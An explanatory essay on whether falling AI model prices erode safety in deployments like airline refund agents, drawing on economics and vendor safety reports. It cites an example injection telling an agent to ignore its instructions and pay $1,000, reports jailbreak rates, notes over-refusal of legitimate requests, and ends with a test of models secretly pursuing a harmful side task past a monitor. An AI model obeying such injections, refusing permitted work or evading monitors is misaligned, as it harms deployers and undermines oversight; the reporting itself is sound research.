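# How price competition among AI model vendors affects safety in customer-facing deployments

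## What a business buys when it buys a model, and where safety comes from

Many businesses answer their customers through support agents, shopping assistants and similar systems built on large language models, which are programs that generate text and can operate other software. Most of these businesses buy access to a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of developing their own. Prices fell sharply in 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports a single cut of 80 percent for the small model Luna. Whether cheaper models make customers less safe depends on the whole system they deal with, not only on the model.

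An airline might put an AI support agent on its website and let it issue refunds. When a passenger writes that she wants to cancel her flight, the airline's software sends the model her message, the airline's standing instructions, its refund rules and a list of tools, which are functions the model can call. The model generates either a reply or a tool call. If it generates a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the case closes.

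*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates such an airline, with 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools, six of which change the records. The prompt for a successor to that test, reproduced in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), includes tools for cancelling a reservation, changing its passengers, sending a travel certificate and transferring the customer to human staff. The agent should refuse some requests. For example, the test airline's policy forbids changes to a basic economy ticket, so a correct agent declines and offers to cancel and rebook instead.

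### The companies behind one conversation

The vendor develops the model and either sells access to it or releases its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. A hosting provider runs the model on its own machines. The deployer, here the airline, offers it to customers, who usually see only the airline's logo.

One company can fill several of these roles. AWS's *Transforming customer service with agentic AI and Amazon Nova at Ryanair* describes an assistant for which Amazon is both the model vendor, with Nova 2 Lite, and the hosting provider, with its Bedrock platform. Ryanair, the deployer, has 120,000 chat interactions a day and built the assistant with Cation Consulting, a software firm.

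Other supply chains are longer, or leave the vendor out. Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and also through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and on some of those platforms the cloud company runs the service and sends the bill. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone may download, run and alter, so many hosting providers can sell access to the same model, and marketplaces such as OpenRouter pass each request to one of them. An airline that buys this way may have no contract with the vendor. An airline can also buy a finished agent, as Southwest Airlines did with Salesforce's Agentforce.

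### Tokens and prices

Vendors charge by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of a word. Input tokens are everything the airline's software sends to the model, and output tokens are what the model generates. Cached tokens are input that the provider has recently processed and kept, such as refund rules that accompany every message, and they cost a small fraction of the normal input rate. OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens of each type by the rate for that type and adds up the results.

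Suppose a refund conversation takes 10,000 fresh input tokens, 30,000 cached ones and 2,000 output tokens. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed its cheapest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million input tokens, $0.01 per million cached tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model (one of the most capable on sale), were $8, $0.20 and $40. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same input and output rates for GPT-6.2 Astra. Excluding a small surcharge for storing text in the cache, the conversation costs about a quarter of a cent on Haiku and about 17 cents on Fable. For 120,000 such conversations a day, the airline would pay roughly $280 a day with Haiku or $20,000 with Fable.

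These are list prices. The effective price is what a buyer pays on average, given its discounts, caching and mix of models. In the Fable example, caching alone lowers the average from about $9.50 per million tokens to about $4. Anthropic also negotiates volume discounts case by case. An airline can lower its effective price even if list prices stay the same, by sending easy questions to a small model and keeping a more capable one for refund decisions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests dividing work between models in this way. Even list prices are hard to compare, because vendors divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic estimates that its newer models turn the same text into about 30 percent more tokens than its older ones.

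The airline cares about the cost per resolved conversation, which can look quite different from the cost per token. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. DeepSeek R1 solved five tasks for $30.18, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 27 for $180.49. The total for Claude Opus 4.1 was six times as high, but its cost per solved task was only slightly higher, at $6.68 compared with $6.04. Both models are long out of date, but the same calculation still applies. It leaves out what the airline spends on staff to clean up the failures.

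Some sellers of finished agents charge by the conversation instead. The software company Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its support agent, Fin, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. A conversation also counts as resolved when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, even if the customer was satisfied with a false answer. Intercom drops the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. The deployer pays the same price per resolution whichever model Fin runs on, so Intercom keeps any savings from using a cheaper one.

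### What counts as safe

Safety here means that the system does not harm anyone through what it writes or does, both in ordinary use and when someone tries to manipulate it. Robustness is the part of safety that describes how well a model keeps to its rules when users try to talk it out of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists wrong information, broken policies, incomplete transactions and misread requests as typical failures of customer service agents. These are safety failures only when they harm someone. An agent that gives a passenger false information about her rights has harmed her, while one that cannot complete her booking and hands her to a colleague has wasted her time, which is a quality problem.

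In a well-known case of false advice, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022. According to its answer, travellers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages. The customer bore the loss for 15 months, and the deployer had to cover it only because the customer pursued a claim.

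Unauthorized concessions harm the deployer directly. OpenAI's guide illustrates them with a message that tells a refund agent to ignore its previous instructions and pay out $1,000. This is a prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow the writer's instructions instead of the deployer's. If it works on an airline's agent, the airline loses the money, and its other customers are hardly affected.

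Leaked personal data mostly harms people outside the business. The sample customer record that Yao and colleagues print contains a home address, an email address, a date of birth and the last four digits of two credit cards, along with the name and birth date of a saved travelling companion. An agent that reads this record out to an impostor harms both the customer and the companion, who may never have used the chat.

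Discriminatory treatment means the agent handles the same request differently for different kinds of people, for example by waiving a fee for a passenger who writes fluent English but charging it to one who does not. This harms customers, who will rarely know because they don't see how others are treated. Yao and colleagues name consistency across users as a requirement for such agents, and *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, an extension of their test that varies the simulated customers' personas partly to check fairness.

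Only an agent with real powers can take harmful tool actions. If an airline's agent cancels the wrong reservation, it may strand a family, including members who never contacted the airline, and the airline has to pay to rebook them. People with no connection to the airline can also be harmed, for instance if someone uses its chat window to write a convincing fraud message to a stranger.

### Where safety comes from

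No single component makes the refund agent safe. Several layers contribute, and different companies control and pay for them.

| Layer | Who controls it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tuning | The vendor; with open weights, also anyone who retrains the model | The vendor, which recovers the cost through its prices |
| The vendor's filters | The vendor, on services where it applies them | The vendor, in the same way |
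| Numerical precision | Whoever runs the model | The hosting provider, in hardware |
| System prompt | The deployer | The deployer, in staff time and input tokens |
| Guardrails | The deployer, often with a supplier's software | The deployer, in extra model calls and slower replies |
| Limits on tools | The deployer | The deployer, in engineering time |
| Handover to a human | The deployer | The deployer, in wages |

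Safety tuning trains a model to refuse harmful requests and to keep to its instructions under pressure. A vendor can also add filters that check requests and answers, and it may adapt its safeguards to each model it sells. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards adapted to the abilities of each of three models, of which Luna is the cheapest. Filters that run on the vendor's servers are not included with downloaded parameters, so a deployer that gets an open-weight model from another host receives, at most, the vendor's safety tuning. The host also chooses the numerical precision at which it stores the model's parameters, and low precision can change what the model generates.

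The system prompt is the deployer's standing instructions, covering the airline's rules, the tone and the topics to avoid. It costs little to write and is easy to change, but it works only as far as the model follows it, which depends on the vendor's tuning.

Guardrails are filters, classifiers or rules outside the model that check what goes in or comes out. OpenAI's guide lists classifiers that flag off-topic questions and attempts at manipulation, a filter for personal data in the agent's answers, and simple rules such as blocklists and limits on message length. AWS says Ryanair's assistant uses several models to score every answer before the customer sees it. Each check adds a step to the processing of every message.

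Limits on tools are different because ordinary code can enforce them. In the τ-bench airline, a payment method that is not in the customer's profile produces an error, even if the customer has persuaded the model to accept it. No such check covers the number of bags to charge for. The model has to work out that number from the allowance for the customer's membership tier and cabin, then enter it. The choice of model therefore affects whether the baggage charge is right, but not whether the payment rule holds. The deployer decides which rules to enforce in code and which to leave to the model. Southwest took a cautious approach, according to Salesforce's *Southwest Airlines® gives every traveler always-on service with Agentforce* (2026). Its assistant answers from approved material and sends customers who want to change a booking to the airline's own booking site.

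Handing a case to a human is the last resort and probably the most expensive safeguard per case, since the airline wanted to save on staff wages. Southwest's assistant may ask for clarification at most twice before it hands over a case, and it hands over safety and legal matters immediately. A deployer can also require human approval for particular actions. OpenAI's developer tools let a run pause before a sensitive tool call, such as cancelling an order, until someone approves or rejects it.

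### How a model gets cheaper

A vendor can cut its price by accepting a lower margin. OpenAI's price list, for example, carried a promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol until the end of November 2026. If an airline runs the model at such a discount, its customers talk to the same agent as before.

A vendor or host can also serve the same model more efficiently. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes several ways. Better load balancing spreads requests so that fewer chips sit idle. Rewritten kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the model's arithmetic, helped cut serving costs by 20 percent. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens at once and the main model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. These methods are meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, but a faulty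 kernel could still alter the output. OpenAI uses software that tests for such errors.

A smaller model has fewer parameters, so each token takes less computation. It is a different model from a larger one with the same family name, with its own training and behavior.

Distillation is a common way to make a small model good for its size. The developer collects outputs from a large model, the teacher, and trains a smaller one, the student, to imitate them. The student learns from what those examples contain, so if they are all successful refund conversations, it never sees how the teacher responds to a fraudster.

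Quantization stores a model's parameters in fewer bits. Most models use 16 bits for each parameter, as OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* explains, and a host can convert them to eight or four. Four bits can represent only 16 distinct values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so the conversion rounds each parameter to a nearby value. At four bits, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 35 gigabytes of memory instead of 140, and runs on fewer or cheaper chips. Each rounding error is small, but the errors affect every calculation, and OpenRouter warns that quantized models may do worse on some prompts. Two hosts can therefore sell the same open-weight model under the same name at different prices and with somewhat different behaviour.

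A lower price may or may not come with a change in how the agent treats customers. If the vendor cuts its margin or serves the model more efficiently, the airline pays less for the same refund agent. If the airline switches to a smaller, distilled or quantized model because that model has become cheap, it is running a different agent, even though the system prompt and tools are unchanged.

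## The case that price competition erodes safety

On the pessimistic view, price competition keeps pushing airlines and other deployers towards cheaper, less safe models, which leaves their customers with worse agents. An airline comparing two models can look up each vendor's prices and count how many test conversations each model resolves. But on this view, it has no figure for how often each model would give a passenger's address to a persistent impostor. A vendor that works to prevent such leaks has to recover the cost through its price, and the airline won't pay extra for something it can't see. A rival that skips the work can charge less and win the contract. Neither company bears all of the resulting harm, because part of it falls on people who had no say in the purchase, such as the passenger whose address leaked.

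Economists worked out most of this argument long before language models existed, using examples such as used cars and appliance motors. In 2026, others modelled rivalry between AI developers, but their models are about speed, so applying them to prices takes some care.

### Safe and unsafe models at one price

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains why good used cars can disappear from the market. Sellers know whether a used car is a lemon, meaning a bad car, but buyers don't. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average car on offer. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on offer then gets worse, and the price falls further.

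In Akerlof's numerical example, the market collapses. The quality of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to buyers, so they won't pay 1 for it. The same thing happens at every other price, so nobody trades, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

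A market for models could unravel in a similar way. Suppose a safe model costs its vendor $0.50 per million tokens and an unsafe one costs $0.40, because its vendor skips $0.10 worth of tuning, filtering and testing. An airline would pay up to $0.60 for the safe model but only $0.42 for the unsafe one, which it expects to cost it another $0.18 in mistaken refunds and compensation. But it can't tell which is which. If half of the models on sale are safe, the airline will pay up to $0.51 for a model of unknown safety, which is just enough to cover a safe vendor's costs. If only 40 percent are safe, it will pay no more than about $0.49. Safe vendors then leave the market because they would lose money on every sale, and the airline buys an unsafe model for $0.40 to $0.42. That sale creates two cents of value per million tokens, compared with the 10 cents that the sale of a safe model would have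 created.

Unlike the owner of a lemon, who can't turn it into a good car, a vendor can choose how safe to make its model. But Akerlof's explanation of the incentive still applies. When buyers judge by an average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. If one of 20 equal-sized vendors spends 10 cents per million tokens to make its model safe, the average improves slightly, and the airline will pay any of the 20 about 0.9 cents more.

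Better information would not solve the whole problem, because the buyer does not bear all the harm. Suppose the airline knows which model is unsafe, and the expected harm is still $0.18, but only $0.08 of it falls on the airline. The other $0.10 falls on passengers who are never compensated. The airline saves $0.10 by choosing the unsafe model and loses only $0.08, so it buys that model even though the total harm is larger than the saving.

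### The margin that keeps a vendor honest

An airline that buys tokens every month can take its business elsewhere. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) show that the threat of losing future sales keeps a seller honest only if the seller earns a large enough margin on them. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of the good version, an honest seller makes nothing on future sales and loses nothing when buyers leave, so it will always cheat. Klein and Leffler liken the extra that buyers must pay above this cost to "protection money". They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who in 1776 attributed the high wages of goldsmiths to the precious metals that customers entrust to them.

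A small calculation gives the size of the margin. Suppose a vendor earns a margin of *m* per unit above the cost of a safe model, and could save *s* per unit by secretly skimping on safety. In each period, buyers discover the skimping with probability *d* and then never buy from this vendor again. At an interest rate of *r* per period, a margin of *m* in every future period is worth *m*/*r* today.

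Skimping for one period brings in an extra *s*. It also puts all the future margins at risk, and the expected loss is *d* × *m*/*r*. The vendor stays honest if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*d* × *m*/*r* ≥ *s*, or, rearranged, *m* ≥ *s* × *r*/*d*.

Suppose a vendor saves $0.10 per million tokens by skimping on safety, the interest rate is 2 percent a month, and the chance of discovery is 5 percent a month. The margin required to deter skimping is $0.10 × 0.02/0.05 = $0.04 per million tokens. At that margin, future sales are worth $2.00 today for every million tokens the vendor sells per month, so a 5 percent chance of losing them costs $0.10, exactly what skimping saves. If competition drives the margin down to $0.02, future sales are worth only $1.00 and the expected loss falls to $0.05, so skimping becomes profitable.

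Klein and Leffler assume that all buyers learn of any cheating by the next period, so *d* is 1. This example adds slower discovery to their model, though they note that the required margin rises if buyers share less information or forget. The result is sensitive to the speed of discovery and to several other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Required margin per million tokens |
|---|---|
| No change | $0.04 |
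| Buyers always discover skimping within a month | $0.002 |
| The chance of discovery is 10 percent a month | $0.02 |
| A vendor caught skimping loses only half its sales | $0.08 |
| The vendor's sales grow by 1 percent a month | About $0.02 |

The calculation also assumes that nobody can enforce the vendor's promises in court, that its managers care only about money and that it expects to stay in business indefinitely. If courts could enforce the promises or the managers valued honesty, a thinner margin would be enough. But if everyone knows the date of the vendor's last sale, no margin is high enough, because the vendor has no later sales to lose.

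The saving from skimping can also change. If a vendor's filters become half as expensive to run, leaving them out saves half as much, and the required margin halves too. A price cut that comes from cheaper computing is therefore much less worrying than one that comes out of the vendor's margin.

In Klein and Leffler's model, the profit margin that keeps sellers honest survives competition. Buyers know what each level of quality costs to produce, so they refuse any price too low to sustain that margin, and new rivals can't win customers by undercutting it. Rivals instead spend money on things like logos and advertising, which work like a deposit because they become worthless if buyers leave. The argument that price competition erodes AI safety therefore depends on buyers being unable to work out the minimum price, which seems plausible. A vendor that halves its price may have found a more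 efficient way to run the same model, accepted a lower margin or skipped some safety work, and an airline can't tell which from the price list.

Klein and Leffler subtract only the costs that a seller could recover by leaving the market, so the margin in their argument is larger than a vendor's profit. A frontier vendor can't recover what it spent training its model, so nearly everything it charges above the cost of running the model is margin it could lose, even in a year when it makes an overall loss. A hosting provider that rents chips by the month and runs someone else's open-weight model has much less margin to lose. It also competes with other hosts that sell the same model, and it can cut its costs by storing the model at lower precision, which may or may not make it less safe. If the argument holds at all, it probably holds first for these hosts.

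Buyers must also know which firm made a bad product. Klein and Leffler point out that if they don't, the whole industry loses future sales, and each firm has less reason to keep its quality up. A deployer that lets a marketplace pick a host for each request could be in this position if it notices worse answers but doesn't check which host produced them.

The chance of discovery also depends on the kind of harm. Wrong refunds turn up in an airline's accounts within weeks, but a weakness that leads to one large data leak every few years may never show up during a contract. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead frontier AI companies to invest in preventing many types of accident, which is hard to separate from improving the product. But preventing rare catastrophes gives them no reliable advantage over their rivals. By the same reasoning,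 price competition should do the least damage to the kinds of safety that an airline notices every day.

### Two models of racing to be first

Two economic models from 2026 give other grounds for pessimism about competition between AI developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of gaining the large rewards of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would harm everyone, including firms that stayed out of the race.

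When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed and a smaller share into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Dziuda said in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm them anyway.

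Giving firms more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, but raises that risk when there are many. A firm can sometimes improve matters by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach, since its rivals should then slow down too.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model when two firms launch AI products that neither knows to be safe. A firm that launches in the first of two periods learns during that period whether its product is safe. It earns a profit if the product is safe, but an unsafe product causes a disaster, and the firm pays for some or all of the damage and withdraws it. A firm that waits can test its product privately, although the test may miss a danger. The two products' risks are correlated because developers build on similar technology. A firm that launches first with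 a safe product keeps more than half of the market if its rival joins later.

Choi and colleagues define a race to the bottom as a case in which both firms launch immediately although their joint profit would be highest if both waited. Their formulas can produce a simple example. Suppose each product has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, the correlation is 0.5, tests are perfect and the first mover keeps 75 percent of the market. A monopolist with a safe product earns 1 per period, and one with an unsafe product pays 4.5 for the disaster. If both periods count equally, each firm can expect the following profit:

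| | The rival waits | The rival launches immediately |
|---|---|---|
| The firm waits | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| The firm launches immediately | 0.52 | 0.39 |

Each firm makes more profit by launching immediately, whatever its rival does, so both launch and each expects a profit of 0.39. If both had waited for their test results, each would have expected 0.44, and the tests would have caught every unsafe product.

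Such a race is more likely when the first mover gains a bigger advantage and when the safety of the firms' products is more strongly correlated. If the products are similar and one is safe, the other probably is too, so the firms expect to share the market later, and a head start is worth the most when they do.

The opposite distortion can appear when tests are poor and the two products are very similar. Each firm then prefers that the other go first, because the rival's success or failure reveals a lot about its own product. One or both may hold back even though launching together would earn them more in total. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only for the firms' joint profit. If a disaster would be bad enough for society and both periods count equally, it is best for society that neither firm launches early. As the chance that a product is unsafe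 rises, the model's outcome shifts from a race to the bottom to insufficient entry. At still higher risk, neither firm would launch early even if the two could coordinate.

### How a race on price differs

Neither model is about a vendor that skimps on safety to offer an airline a lower price. Choi and colleagues leave price competition and the choice of how much to invest in safety out of their main model. Other recent models of AI races also focus on speed. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) choose only how fast to develop, from a full pause to maximum speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes customers, who use the computing power left over from research, but serving them adds nothing to the payoff the labs compete for.

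In a speed race, a lab that spends another six months on safety testing may lose the lead for good. In a price race, safety costs money, but a vendor that loses an airline's business this month can try again next month with a lower price. In Klein and Leffler's account, the prospect of repeat business is what makes a vendor's reputation valuable. A lab that expects one victory to settle everything has much less reason to protect its reputation. The two races also differ in who is harmed. In the racing models, a catastrophe destroys the winner's rivals along with everyone else, so every lab has some selfish reason for caution. If an airline's agent leaks passenger records, the model vendor's rivals lose nothing and may gain a customer.

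Government support for open-weight models could ease the race for speed among AI labs but worsen the race on price. In Gan's model, labs that all published their capability findings immediately would slow down to the pace that is best for them as a group, because none of them could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-source or open-weight AI as a way to weaken first-mover advantages. But open weights also let any number of hosting providers sell the same model, which lowers the profit margin that gives a host a reason to stay honest.

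The collective trap does carry over. All vendors might prefer a market in which everyone pays for safety work, yet each gains by skimping while the others don't. But a vendor that promises to keep its standards up is in a weaker position than the cautious firm in the Chicago model, because rivals in a speed race can relax when one firm slows down, while rivals competing on price have no such reason to follow. If buyers can't see the difference, those rivals take the careful vendor's customers.

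The idea that firms under pressure have less to spend on safety is harder to apply to AI vendors. Price cuts can shrink a vendor's budget, but in the Chicago model a smaller budget raises the risk only when there are few firms. In a crowded market it lowers the risk, because firms would have spent most of the extra money on speed.

The most direct link between price competition and safety is in an appendix by Choi and colleagues. In their model, profit per customer falls slightly when both firms are in the market, as it would if they undercut each other. Launching early then becomes less attractive to each firm, but the firms' joint gain from launching early falls even faster. A race to the bottom therefore occurs under a wider range of conditions in the cases they examine where one is possible. Where firms tend to hold back, the effects are mixed. Thinner profits can thus make premature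 launches more common, at least in theory. The result does not apply to a vendor that launches on time but spends less on filters.

### What has to be true

Falling prices can harm an airline's passengers only if the airline moves work to a cheaper model or stays with a vendor or host that secretly lowers its standards. If the airline instead buys a better model for the same money, competition benefits passengers.

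For price competition to erode safety, the cheaper model must also be less safe in ways that matter for the job. A small model might be easier to talk into writing malware but still handle refunds and personal data as safely as a larger one, especially if the airline enforces its most important rules in code.

Finally, the argument requires that buyers cannot tell how safe a model is. If an airline could compare the safety of two models as easily as their prices, a careful vendor could charge for its safety work. That would remove the lemons problem and most of vendors' incentive to skimp on safety, although passengers would still be exposed to harms that cost the airline nothing.

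## The case that price competition leaves safety intact or improves it

On the optimistic view, a price cut usually means that a vendor has found a cheaper way to run its models, so the airline's passengers deal with the same agent as before or a better one that used to be too expensive. Nolan (2026) reported in *What slowdown?* that when OpenAI and Anthropic released competing models within hours of each other in September 2026, each explained its price cuts by saying it was passing efficiency savings on to customers. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the financial software company Ramp, told Nolan that technology markets have traditionally worked this way, with good products getting cheaper.

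Kharazian was talking about profits, and neither vendor claimed that low prices make models safer. Whether they do depends on how much safety work costs and what a vendor loses by skipping it. Klein and Leffler give the optimists some support on the second point, because sellers in their model stay honest when they have enough future sales to protect.

### The same model for less

For example, OpenAI cut Luna's input price from about $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens in July 2026, three weeks after the model's launch. AWS matched the cut the same day in *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026), which recommended Luna for customer-service automation, among other uses. An airline that already ran its support agent on Luna through AWS could keep the same model at a fifth of the input price, and OpenAI's safety tests from three weeks earlier still applied.

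It is less clear that efficiency gains account for the whole 80 percent cut. Besides the 20 percent saving from faster kernels, OpenAI reports that better speculative decoding made token generation over 15 percent more efficient. If both gains applied in full to Luna, together they would lower its running cost by about 30 percent. OpenAI also credits load balancing with a dramatic saving but gives no figure. The published figures therefore leave most of the cut unexplained.

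Part of the price cut may have come out of OpenAI's margin. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and Kharazian sees a price war reducing both companies' ability to profit. If OpenAI only earned less on each token, passengers would notice nothing at first. But a thinner margin would leave OpenAI with less profit to lose if customers caught it skimping.

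The argument also applies only to a model whose price has fallen, and vendors replace their models quickly. GPT-6 Luna followed less than eleven weeks after GPT-5.6 Luna, at half the input price, and it behaves differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna's answers on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, were about 35 percent shorter than its predecessor's and scored 1.3 points lower. Its score rose by 5.1 points on a version of the test for health professionals. An airline that upgrades to save money therefore has to test its agent again.

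### Spreading the cost of safety work

A vendor pays for most safety tuning and testing once per model, however many tokens it sells. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for weaknesses in GPT-6 Astra took 200,000 hours of computing on a standard chip. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $400,000, or less than half a cent per million tokens if spread over 100 trillion tokens. The estimate leaves out staff and some of the computing, so the full cost is higher.

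Suppose all the safety work on a small model costs $10 million. The vendor sells 100 trillion tokens at $1.00 per million and then cuts the price by 80 percent. It also runs a filter that costs two cents per million tokens.

| | Before the cut | After the cut, if sales triple | After the cut, if sales grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million | $60 million | $200 million |
| One-off safety work per million tokens | $0.10 | $0.03 | $0.01 |
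| One-off safety work as a share of revenue | 10% | 17% | 5% |
| Filter as a share of revenue | 2% | 10% | 10% |

The one-off work costs less per token whenever sales grow. Its cost falls as a share of revenue only if sales grow more than fivefold, because the price fell to a fifth of what it was. The filter takes a larger share of revenue however much the vendor sells.

A vendor that can afford safety work still needs a reason to do it, and higher sales can provide one. Suppose the work costs $10 million, the vendor's future margins are worth $100 million, and there is a 5 percent chance that buyers will discover the vendor skipped the work and leave for good. Skipping it saves $10 million against an expected loss of $5 million, so skipping pays. If sales triple at the same margin per token, the expected loss rises to $15 million and skipping no longer pays. But if sales triple because of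 a price cut that reduces the margin per token by two thirds, the expected loss stays at $5 million.

The fixed-cost argument is strongest for large vendors. A small vendor that sells one trillion tokens would need to charge an extra $10 per million to cover the same $10 million of work, so it will probably do much less. The argument is also weaker when vendors replace their models quickly. A vendor that releases a new model every three months has less time to spread the cost than one that releases a model once a year, although it can reuse some of its training data and tests.

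Safeguards that run on every request are the main exception. OpenAI added monitoring for unintended behaviour to all of Astra's work with tools, at what it calls a "significant compute cost". GPT-6 Luna kept the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Luna, a choice OpenAI bases on Luna's lower capabilities, not on cost. Still, a monitor that costs two cents per million tokens would equal 0.25% of the price of a model that sells for $8 per million input tokens, but 20% of Luna's input price of $0.10.

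### Cheaper safeguards

Vendors have been making safety filters cheaper. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced filters that check the inputs and outputs of its Claude models, mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Anthropic's tests against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, the filters lowered the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and caused the model to refuse an additional 0.38 percent of harmless requests.

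Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how a second version lowered running costs. The first change replaced the separate input and output filters with a single filter that checks both sides of a conversation together. This more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks but needed 50 percent more computing. The second change added a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the model has already computed while generating its answer, so it needs almost no extra computing. The probe screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to the larger filter.

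The new system adds about 1 percent to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper describing it, reports that it costs a fortieth as much as using the combined filter alone. In a month of real use, it refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past it and found one serious weakness. So in roughly a year, the extra cost fell by more than 95 percent while the protection improved. If the cost of the two-cent filter in the example fell by the same percentage, it would make up less than half a percent of the new price, down from 10 percent.

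The 1 percent figure comes from Claude Opus 4, a large model, and a filter of the same size would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a small one. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic used the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added about 25 percent to the cost. Using Haiku to screen requests to Haiku could roughly double the cost, because the same model would process the text twice. Probes largely avoid this problem because they reuse the computation of the model they protect. But OpenAI has to train its version separately for each model, and it introduced the technique on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two more expensive models in that family.

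Small classifiers that run outside the model have become cheap too. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) evaluates two open-weight models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that sort content according to a written policy supplied by the user. The models are free to download, so the user pays only to run them. OpenAI uses a similar model in its own service, after a fast classifier picks out the conversations that need a closer look.

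The vendors' filters aren't designed to catch an airline's customer-service agent promising a passenger a refund she can't have. OpenAI's two-stage system looks for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, and Anthropic built its classifiers mainly for weapons risks, so such a promise will pass both. A classifier with a custom policy could look for these promises, but someone has to write the policy and pay to run the classifier. Anthropic advises developers who build on Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest model, to add their own safeguards (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*).

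### What vendors risk and what they test

When a vendor sells cheap and expensive models under one name, a safety failure in a cheap model can hurt sales of the expensive ones. If OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna leaked passenger records, for example, airlines might also stop buying Astra. This partly answers the worry that thin margins give vendors little reason to invest in safety. Even if OpenAI earned nothing on Luna, it would still have profits on other models to protect.

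OpenAI and Anthropic test their small models and, in many areas, publish the results alongside those of larger models. Anthropic summarises its findings in its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). Most of these tests measure the model alone, without the vendor's filters.

| Test | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks resisted, across five categories (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Luna: 73–89% | GPT-6 Astra: 92–98% |
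| Safe responses to severe biology requests (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Luna: 98.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 99.8% |
| Prompt injection succeeds within 15 attempts (Anthropic) | Claude Haiku 5.5: 7.1% | Claude Opus 5.5: 1.0% |
| Harmful coding requests refused (Anthropic) | Claude Haiku 5.5: 84.3% | Claude Opus 5.5: 81.0% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused (Anthropic) | Claude Haiku 5.5: 82.6% | Claude Opus 5.5: 79.5% |

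The small models do worse when someone works to manipulate them, but about as well, or slightly better, when someone asks directly for harmful help. The tool-use part of the prompt injection test is probably the most relevant to a refund agent, and there attackers succeeded 4.0 percent of the time against Haiku. Most of Haiku's remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its screen (24.4 percent), which an airline's agent has little reason to do. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests, which an airline would notice as a quality problem.

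Lower capability can make a model safer. Anthropic tested whether its models could secretly carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job. An automated monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. On one such test, Haiku succeeded 6 percent of the time and Opus 49 percent, partly because Haiku often declined to try.

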